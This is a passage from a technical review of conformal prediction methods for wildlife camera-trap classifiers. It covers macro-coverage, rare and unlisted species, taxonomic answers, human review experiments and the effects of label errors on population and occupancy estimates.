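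score = −p(y|x) / p(y),

where p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for label y and p(y) is the label's share of the training images. They call this prevalence-adjusted softmax (PAS), and they prove that if both quantities are exactly right, no other rule achieves higher macro-coverage with the same average set size.

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.70 for deer, 0.24 for fox and 0.04 for lynx. Dividing each probability by the species' training frequency in the table gives 0.70/0.80 ≈ 0.9 for deer, 0.24/0.15 = 1.6 for fox and 0.04/0.01 = 4 for lynx. Lynx now enters the set first, and deer enters last of the three. A PAS set can therefore leave out the classifier's top guess, which could puzzle a reviewer.

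The threshold comes from the usual formula, so PAS keeps the 90% guarantee for overall coverage. It carries no guarantee for macro-coverage.

Their other method, Interp-Q, keeps the LAC score and blends two thresholds:

threshold for species y = τ · (species-specific threshold) + (1 − τ) · (shared threshold),

with infinite thresholds replaced by 1, the highest possible score. If the shared threshold is 0.90 and a rare species has no finite threshold of its own, τ = 0.9 gives 0.99, so the species needs a probability of at least 1% to enter. With τ = 0.99 it needs 0.1%, and with τ = 1 it always enters. This is why set sizes explode only when τ is very close to 1.

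Interp-Q guarantees only 80% overall coverage for a 90% target. A miss requires a score above the lower of the two thresholds, and scores can exceed each threshold up to 10% of the time, so misses can total up to 20%. Measured coverage stayed at 90% or above.

Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset and set α = 0.1:

| Method | Pl@ntNet: overall, macro, labels | iNaturalist: overall, macro, labels |
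|---|---|---|
| LAC, shared threshold | 90.7%, 52.5%, 1.6 | 90.2%, 84.9%, 10.9 |
| PAS, shared threshold | 90.2%, 75.5%, 2.6 | 90.0%, 87.5%, 11.3 |
| Interp-Q, τ = 0.9 | 90.1%, 67.1%, 2.2 | 90.7%, 89.1%, 16.8 |
| Interp-Q, τ = 0.99 | 90.5%, 78.5%, 4.0 | 92.3%, 92.4%, 31.1 |
| Interp-Q, τ = 0.999 | 90.8%, 85.6%, 7.6 | 93.4%, 94.7%, 55.8 |
| Species-specific thresholds | 91.2%, 97.6%, 780 | 95.4%, 99.2%, 7,430 |

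(The paper's text attributes the sets of 7.6 and 55.8 labels to τ = 0.99, but its tables appear to list them under 0.999.)

On Pl@ntNet, PAS raised macro-coverage by 23 points while adding one label per set, which looks like a very good tradeoff. The gain on iNaturalist was small, probably because its images are spread more evenly across species and LAC already did fairly well there.

PAS also reduced the number of Pl@ntNet species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180. These counts are less reliable than the averages, because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images. A species with a true coverage of 80% and a single test image has a 20% chance of being counted as having coverage of 50% or less. Macro-coverage is an average over species, so chance errors in either direction largely cancel out.

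No choice of score can make up for a classifier that has hardly learned a species. For *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub with four example images, PAS sets contained six labels on average but never included the correct one.

When some species matter more to a survey than others, the user can apply a weighted version of PAS, which multiplies each ratio by a weight the user chooses. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to the 33 Pl@ntNet species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as at risk or near threatened. As the weight increased, coverage of these species rose and the prediction sets grew slightly, while coverage of the other species did not visibly change.

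### A guarantee for the average over species

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, supply the guarantee that PAS lacks. Their method resembles hierarchical conformal prediction, with species in place of camera locations. Let S be the number of species, and let Fₛ(t) be the share of calibration images of species s whose true label has a score of at most t. The threshold is the smallest t for which

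(F₁(t) + … + F_S(t)) / S ≥ 1 − α + Δ, with Δ = 1/(S · n_min),

where n_min is the number of calibration images of the rarest species that has any. The correction Δ allows for the influence of a single image. With 182 species and n_min = 1, it is 0.55 percentage points. With five species it would be 20 points, and every set would contain every label.

A species without calibration images contributes zero to the sum, as if all its scores were infinite. With 182 equally weighted species, n_min = 1 and a 90% target, 18 such species are enough to make the threshold infinite. The method lets a project set these species' weights to zero after counting the calibration images. This makes the sets usable again, but the guaranteed average no longer includes those species.

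The macro-coverage guarantee also doesn't ensure 90% coverage for any individual species. Ten species have a macro-coverage of 90% if nine are always covered and the tenth never is. Overall coverage can still fall below 90% if the common species are the hard ones to cover. A project that wants both averages at 90% can compute a threshold for each with the same score and use the higher one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on reduced versions of the same two datasets, without the rarest species, and averaged over 20 random splits. These are the iNaturalist results for 857 species and a 90% target:

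| Threshold | Score | Macro-coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, ordinary | LAC | 89.4% | 10.1 |
| Shared, ordinary | PAS | 89.8% | 7.2 |
| Shared, for macro-coverage | LAC | 90.1% | 11.3 |
| Shared, for macro-coverage | PAS | 90.1% | 7.5 |
| Species-specific | LAC | 94.0% | 206.4 |

The ordinary threshold was already within a percentage point of the target here, so we can learn little from this test about how much the new threshold helps when species are very unequal. A more informative test on Pl@ntNet used a weighted average in which the rarest tenth of 330 species counted ten times as much as the others. With the ordinary threshold, LAC reached 65.6% and PAS 84.9%, while both reached about 90% with the new threshold.

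PAS gave smaller sets than LAC in these tests, the reverse of the results on the full datasets. On Pl@ntNet with a 95% target, the ordinary threshold gave 3.7 labels with PAS and 5.9 with LAC at the same overall coverage. LAC should have given smaller sets if the classifier's probabilities were right for the test images. Either those probabilities were wrong or the mix of species differed from the training data, so PAS may not give smaller sets with another classifier.

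Neither paper tests new locations. The calibration and test photographs come from the same collections, and no experiment holds out a location or uses iWildCam. The macro-coverage proof compares scores only within each species, so the guarantee should still hold if species frequencies change, but it would not hold if a snowy background raised the scores of every lynx. A project could average coverage over locations within each species and then over species, but most rare species occur at too few cameras for that.

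### Species that are not on the list

Every image of a species that is not on the label list counts as a miss. If 5% of the images show such species, the sets must cover 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the remaining images to reach 90% coverage overall. If 8% do, the sets must cover 97.8% of the rest, and above 10% the target cannot be met.

Calibration images of unlisted species should stay in the calculation with an infinite score, which raises the threshold to compensate for them. If a project deletes them instead, its sets cover 90% of images of listed species but only 85.5% of all images in the first example. The higher threshold still can't add unlisted species to the sets. It raises overall coverage by making the sets longer for listed species such as deer and foxes. It is clearer to report coverage for listed species and the share of unlisted images separately.

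Species lists differ between tools, as *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) notes for the classifiers available for African tropical forests. Even SpeciesNet, with 2,498 categories, lacks some species. Birch and Morris describe how the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained a version on local animals that SpeciesNet lacked, such as the musky rat-kangaroo. By June 2026, Google's repository listed nine such adapted classifiers, each of which needs its own threshold. They range from one covering 13 taxa in Hawaii to one with 212 categories for the Australian state of Victoria.

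Without retraining, a project can change the form of the answer, which also changes what counts as a hit:

| Answer | Hit if the species is listed | Hit if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Set of species | The set contains it | Impossible |
| Set that may include "unknown" | The set contains it | The set contains "unknown" |
| Genus, family or higher group | The group contains it | The group contains it |
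| Set limited to regional species | The set contains it | Impossible |

"Unknown" should not count as correct for a species on the label list, because a program could then reach 100% coverage by returning it for every image. Even with this rule, a program could cover all the unlisted species by adding "unknown" to every set, but the label would then give the reviewer no information.

A useful "unknown" option needs a score that separates unlisted species from listed ones. A simple choice is the highest probability the classifier gives any listed species, with "unknown" added to the prediction set when that probability is low. This fails when the classifier confidently mistakes an unlisted animal for a similar listed species. The project also has to set the threshold using images it already has of unlisted species, and there is little reason to expect the next unexpected animal to resemble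 them.

With a regional list, the definition of a hit stays the same, but more species are unlisted. Removing kangaroos from finished sets in England makes the sets smaller without reducing coverage, unless an escaped one is photographed. If the excluded species make up 1% of the images, coverage falls by at most one percentage point. The risk is greatest in surveys for newly arrived species, because a list of known species excludes them.

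If the project instead removes the kangaroo before the softmax, the other probabilities grow. With 0.60 for kangaroo, 0.30 for red deer and 0.10 for roe deer, removing the kangaroo raises red deer to 0.75 and roe deer to 0.25. Roe deer now passes a cut-off of 0.12 that it missed before. The project must therefore apply the same removal to the calibration images, using the species list for each image's region.

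### Answers at genus or family level

A program can turn an ordinary prediction set into a taxonomic answer by replacing it with the smallest taxonomic group that contains all its labels. In the first example, the half-hidden animal's set of white-tailed deer, mule deer and elk becomes "deer family". Coverage can't fall, because the group contains everything in the set, but the group also includes moose, which the threshold had excluded.

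A project can also calibrate the level of the answer directly. Start from the top label and climb the taxonomy, adding up the probabilities of the species in each group:

1. For each calibration image, find the last group on this path that does not contain the true species. Its total probability is the score. If the top label is right, the score is 0.
2. Compute the threshold from these scores with the usual formula.
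3. For a new image, climb until the group's probability exceeds the threshold, or until only "animal" is left, and return that group.

For the half-hidden animal, the path runs from white-tailed deer (0.46) to the genus it shares with mule deer (0.77) to the deer family (0.97). If the animal is an elk, the score is 0.77, because the genus is the last group on the path that doesn't include elk. An unlisted deer species would have the same finite score, because it also belongs to the family. The main advantage of using these groups instead of a list of species is that the prediction can include an unlisted animal.

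A single group can be far too broad, as with the earlier image that could show either a young deer or a coyote. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms. The first returns a single group from the hierarchy. The second may combine several groups, up to a limit on how complicated the answer can be, which produces smaller sets but makes the search harder. For this image, the second algorithm could return "deer family or coyote".

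*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) also builds sets from groups at different levels, but its guarantee still applies to the individual labels at the bottom of the hierarchy. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 method that limits how far the answer may be from the true label. That method treats a near miss, such as the wrong deer species, as a small error rather than a full miss, so its error rate cannot be compared with ordinary coverage.

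Bhattacharyya and colleagues also test genus-level macro-coverage, which gives each genus equal weight in the average but still counts a hit only if the set contains the right species.

### How SpeciesNet chooses its answer

SpeciesNet combines its classifier with the animal detector MegaDetector. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, found that adding a detector improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset with many rare species. According to Google's documentation, SpeciesNet goes through these rules until one gives an answer:

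1. **Person or vehicle:** a very confident detection settles the label, and a less confident one needs support from the classifier.
2. **Blank:** the classifier must be confident and the detector must see almost no sign of an animal. Above 0.99, the classifier's "blank" is enough by itself.
3. **Region:** if the top species is barred from the given country or US state, SpeciesNet moves up to a higher group that the region allows.
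4. **Rollup:** if no species scores well enough, it moves up to the first genus, family or higher group that does.
5. **Animal:** if the detector is reasonably confident, the answer is "animal".
6. **Unknown:** this is the answer when nothing else applies.

SpeciesNet returns "unknown" when the evidence is weak, so this result doesn't mean that the species is missing from the label list. If an unlisted marsupial gets a high score for another species, SpeciesNet gives it that species' name. The regional rule can catch this error only if it excludes the wrong species from the region.

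The rules are designed to reduce reviewing work and have no stated coverage. Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet names a species for 83% of animals in held-out projects and that 94.5% of those names are correct, so about 78% of animals get the correct species name. They don't say how often the broader answers were right, so the total under the taxonomic definition of a hit could be from 78% to 95%. Anyone who reports such a total should also give the share of answers at each level, because an answer of "animal" is almost always a hit.

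The five labels in SpeciesNet's standard output come from before the regional rule, so a prediction set built from them may still include the kangaroo. Five labels are enough for a LAC set if the cut-off is above 1/6, since the sixth label can't have a higher probability than that. With a lower cut-off, the set may be incomplete. According to the documentation, a user can name target classes and receive the raw logits for all of them. A project could request the logits for its regional list, apply the softmax to them, and calibrate on the resulting probabilities.

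### Reporting species too rare to measure

A bare percentage for a rare species hides how little lies behind it. These are exact 95% binomial intervals for some small counts:

| Encounters covered | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 3% to 100% |
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |

The count should include only one randomly chosen image from each burst, so that it measures encounters. The three red squirrel images in Fergus's test came from one sequence, so they belong in the first row, not the third. Separate bursts may still show the same animal at the same camera, so the number of cameras should be reported with the count. If all ten encounters with a lynx come from one camera, the interval applies to that camera at best.

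Species without test images should stay in the table as "not tested". Pooling all species with fewer than, say, 30 encounters gives a more precise figure for rare species as a group. The report should name the pooled species and give their counts, because one of them may dominate the pool. It should also state which species are included in macro-coverage, because the average depends on them. A project that drops every species with fewer than ten test images will usually report higher macro-coverage than one that keeps them all, even if the classifier and prediction sets are the same.

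## Using prediction sets in wildlife surveys

Once a survey team has a suitable threshold, it must decide how to use each prediction set. An obvious plan is to accept one-label sets automatically, show a person the sets with a few labels, and have that person identify the remaining images without suggested labels. The team can't determine from coverage alone how much work this plan saves or how many errors it leaves.

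### One batch of 10,000 images

Suppose the prediction sets for 10,000 images have exactly 90% coverage overall and the sizes shown below. A reviewer checks 500 images an hour, the rate that Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) assume in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*. The reviewer mislabels 5% of images when working without a set or with one that includes the right species. If the set omits the right species, the reviewer notices half the time and then names the animal correctly.

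| Set | Images | Sets with the right species | Hours of review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label: accept | 6,500 | 6,110 (94%) | 0 | 390 |
| Two to five labels: show the list | 2,500 | 2,200 (88%) | 5 | 260 |
| Empty or over five labels: identify fully | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 7 | 700 |

Reviewing everything by hand would take 20 hours and leave 500 errors. The plan takes 13 fewer hours but leaves 200 more errors. Its final labels are 93% correct, a figure that differs from both the coverage and the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer always picked a species from the list, even when none fitted, 850 errors would remain.

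The team saves time only on images that are accepted without anyone opening them, but these images also contain more than half of the errors. At a site like Wakayama, they would include all the hares that the classifier confidently calls deer. The team should therefore check a random sample of the accepted images. Checking 300 takes 36 minutes and, if the images are independent, is enough to estimate a 6% error rate to within about 2.7 percentage points.

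### Why one-label sets don't have 90% accuracy

Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that keep only the one-label sets to raise a classifier's accuracy. They warn against this with an example with two possible labels. If 80% of images get only the correct label, 10% get only the wrong label and 10% get both, coverage is 90% and accuracy among the one-label sets is 80/90, or 88.9%. Coverage would also be 90% if 90% of images got both labels and 10% got only the wrong one, but then every one-label set would be wrong.

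Their test on photographs of seven skin conditions went much better than this worst case. Overall coverage was close to the target. Coverage varied widely between set sizes, but one-label sets contained the right condition more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose most confident predictions tend to be its most accurate. Conformal prediction does not control how accurate the one-label sets are or how many there are.

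*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) used pictures of birds, cats and dogs to test how selecting prediction sets affects their error rate. It kept only the sets that ruled out "cat" and measured how often they missed the true label. With ordinary conformal sets, the average error rate among the kept sets stayed below the nominal level only when the three animals were equally common. Keeping the classifier's top label whenever it wasn't "cat" gave an error rate far above that level.

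### Controlling the accuracy of accepted answers

Selective classification controls the error rate of the accepted answers directly. It returns the top label if the classifier's confidence is at least λ and otherwise leaves the image to a person. The aim is

P(top label is correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and the procedure for choosing λ may fail to achieve this with a probability of at most δ. Mehrtens and colleagues use a version by Angelopoulos and Bates, which works roughly as follows:

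1. Start with a high cut-off that accepts only the most confident calibration images.
2. Count the wrong top labels among them and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, using the binomial distribution and δ.
3. Lower the cut-off in small steps for as long as the bound is at most α, and use the last cut-off that passes.

For 95% accuracy and δ = 0.1, the procedure needs at least 45 accepted calibration images even if none is wrong, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With 300 accepted images, up to nine may be wrong, so the measured accuracy has to be at least 97%.

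A stricter cut-off doesn't always allow a stronger guarantee, because it leaves fewer calibration images, which loosens the bound. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on tissue images with 1,000 calibration images, the guaranteed accuracy stopped rising once the cut-off rejected about 40% of images. It was higher with 10,000 calibration images.

The guarantee also requires calibration images that represent the site, as the clinic-shift experiment showed for conformal prediction. Like coverage, the guarantee is an average over images, but a project can run the procedure separately for each predicted species. This controls each species' precision, such as the share of images labelled "lynx" that show a lynx. Rare species seldom have enough calibration images for this.

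A team may care more about errors in the finished dataset than about errors among the accepted images. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits errors across the whole dataset, including the items that experts label, and sends experts the items where the model is least certain. In the example above, a limit of 5% would allow 500 errors instead of 700. The method treats expert labels as correct, so any mistakes by the reviewer would add to that total. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, even experts misidentified snow leopards, though they made a third fewer errors than non-experts.

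### Experiments with human reviewers

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined, whereas an ideal decision maker would know how to weigh the options given calibrated probabilities. Ding and colleagues simulated two extremes, an expert who recognises the right species whenever the set includes it and a person who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy for each species equals that species' coverage, while the guesser's accuracy also depends on the size of the set.

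The main experiments with people date from 2023 and 2024 and used classifiers that are now old. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people from the general population. Participants named everyday objects, recognised emotions in online comments or classified names in sentences, with 10 or 20 possible labels. They received no help, the classifier's top three labels, or a conformal set with the same coverage as those three.

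Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists in all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, but they didn't consistently save time. On two of the tasks, including emotions, the classifier's top label was right more often than the people who used its predictions. Participants also did worse with sets than without them on some objects that the classifier recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets.

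Cresswell and colleagues told participants the coverage of the conformal sets, and participants chose an answer from the sets about as often as the stated coverage justified. A survey team that tells reviewers coverage is 90% at a new camera where it is really 80% may therefore lead them to trust the sets too much.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested images that differed from the calibration data. They recruited 600 people online to label ImageNet photographs, and corrupted 12 of each person's 16 images with blur, snow or frost. One group had no help, and the others saw the top label, the top ten labels or a RAPS set with a 95% target. On corrupted images that the classifier still found easy, people were right 79.5% of the time with sets and 89.6% with the top label. The results for hard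 corrupted images were:

| Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets helped greatly in the first row but not in the second. They contained the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted images, while the top ten labels contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. The trial therefore provides little evidence about shifts that reduce coverage, which are the main concern at new cameras. Long lists also had a drawback on ordinary photographs, where 60% of the wrong answers from people given sets came when the right label was on the list.

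In a larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also give an answer outside it. The part of the study in which they had to choose from the set included 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants, according to *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). Forcing a choice seems risky for wildlife surveys, because people will always answer wrongly when the correct species is missing from the set, and the project's staff never find out that the sets are failing.

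*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of test items than for others, and that equalising coverage between the groups widened this gap. Species-specific thresholds could have a similar effect if they mainly give reviewers longer lists for the rarest animals, though nobody seems to have tested this.

There has been little new human data on prediction sets since then. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies when to show people a set, but it reuses answers from the 2023 study. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a new trial with 120 people, which tested marking the uncertain edges of a detector's boxes around objects. The marks cut the time per image by 7.2% and slightly improved the boxes, but the trial didn't involve prediction sets. None of these experiments used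 camera-trap images, and none appears to have recruited ecologists. Ecologists can use the location, the season and the other images in the burst, so they may gain more from a short list, or need it less.

### From image labels to population estimates

Most surveys need to estimate how many animals there are or which sites they use. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) tested in *Confidence Thresholds* whether unreviewed labels could provide such an estimate. They studied Bennett's wallabies and Tasmanian pademelons on King Island in Tasmania, and pooled the two species into one class, "macropod". Over seven weeks, 33 cameras took 118,663 images, which three people needed about two weeks to review.

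The population model uses only whether each camera recorded a macropod in each week. It infers abundance from how often this happens. If a camera has a 20% chance of recording any given animal in a week, it will have a detection in 20% of weeks with one animal nearby and in 67% with five. Anschau and colleagues kept automatic detections above four confidence cut-offs and compared the results with those from the manual review:

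| Cut-off | Estimated abundance | False weekly detections | Missed weekly detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 142 | – | – |
| 0 | 241 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 148 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 117 | 3 | 27 |

A cut-off of 0 gave the most accurate weekly record but the worst abundance estimate. The automatic record agreed with the manual one in 174 of 194 camera-weeks, but the estimate was 70% too high. With a cut-off of 0.75, only 166 camera-weeks agreed, but the estimate was nearly the same as after manual review. Anschau and colleagues infer that recognising truly empty weeks matters more than catching every detection.

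The close match at 0.75 could still be partly luck. The automatic record at that cut-off had 20 fewer weekly detections than the manual one, so different errors may have cancelled out. The 95% interval for the manual estimate is also wide, from 56 to 377, and includes all four automatic estimates. Anschau and colleagues didn't search for the best cut-off, since 0.75 is the default in a common image-review program. They ask for more studies before anyone relies on it. A score of 0.75 can also mean something different with another classifier, depending on how its probabilities are calibrated.

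Occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites that a species uses, are also sensitive to false detections. They allow for animals that a camera misses on some days, but the standard versions treat every recorded detection as real. If a classifier falsely reports badgers on 2% of camera-days, about 45% of the sites without badgers would have at least one false record after 30 days (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45).

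Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, found large errors of this kind using 51,588 expert-labelled images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain. Estimated occupancy for rabbits and hares was 0.24 with expert labels, 0.55 with one classifier and 0.76 with another. For badgers, the same classifiers gave 0.54 and 0.69, below the experts' 0.76. For deer, which were nearly everywhere, both classifiers' estimates matched the experts'. In simulations, low precision damaged the estimates far more than missed detections did.

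Those simulations spread the missed detections at random, but real misses tend to concentrate at certain cameras, and 90% coverage doesn't prevent this. Suppose 20 cameras each take ten badger images and the prediction sets miss the badger in 20 of the 200. If each camera loses one image, badgers are still recorded at all 20 sites. If two forest cameras lose all of theirs, badgers go unrecorded at a tenth of their sites and may seem to avoid forest. In the King Island study, missed macropods were clustered at three sites. The sets also tend to miss rare species more often, which can bias the estimates for those species at every site.

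A team also can't enter the sets directly into a population model. Counting every listed species as detected would add at least two false records for each image of a single animal that gets a three-label set. Counting only one-label sets would drop the difficult images, which come disproportionately from certain sites and species. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* instead includes the classifier's false detections in the model.

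Haucke and colleagues combine such a model with selective review. Their method, ACORN, treats classifier scores as uncertain evidence and asks an expert to review the camera-days expected to reduce uncertainty in the occupancy estimates the most. They simulated the review on iWildCam images with SpeciesNet scores, for the 25 most common species. For half of the species, the estimated occupancy probabilities came close to those from full labelling after 50 or fewer reviewed camera-days. This took up to 125 camera-days when the expert started with the highest scores and up to 375 with random selection. At 500 images an hour, reviewing 50 camera-days takes about 3.5 hours per species, while labelling everything would take 125 hours. The test leaves out the rare species for which Santoro and colleagues found some of the largest biases.

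Anschau and colleagues suggest a simpler way to save time for models that use only weekly detections. A reviewer can stop at the first confirmed animal in each camera-week. In their data, 162 of the 194 camera-weeks contained a macropod, so only the other 32 would have needed a complete review. Reviewers could work faster still by starting with images whose prediction set contains only "macropod". A wrong set would then take the reviewer a few seconds to reject and wouldn't add a false detection to the model.
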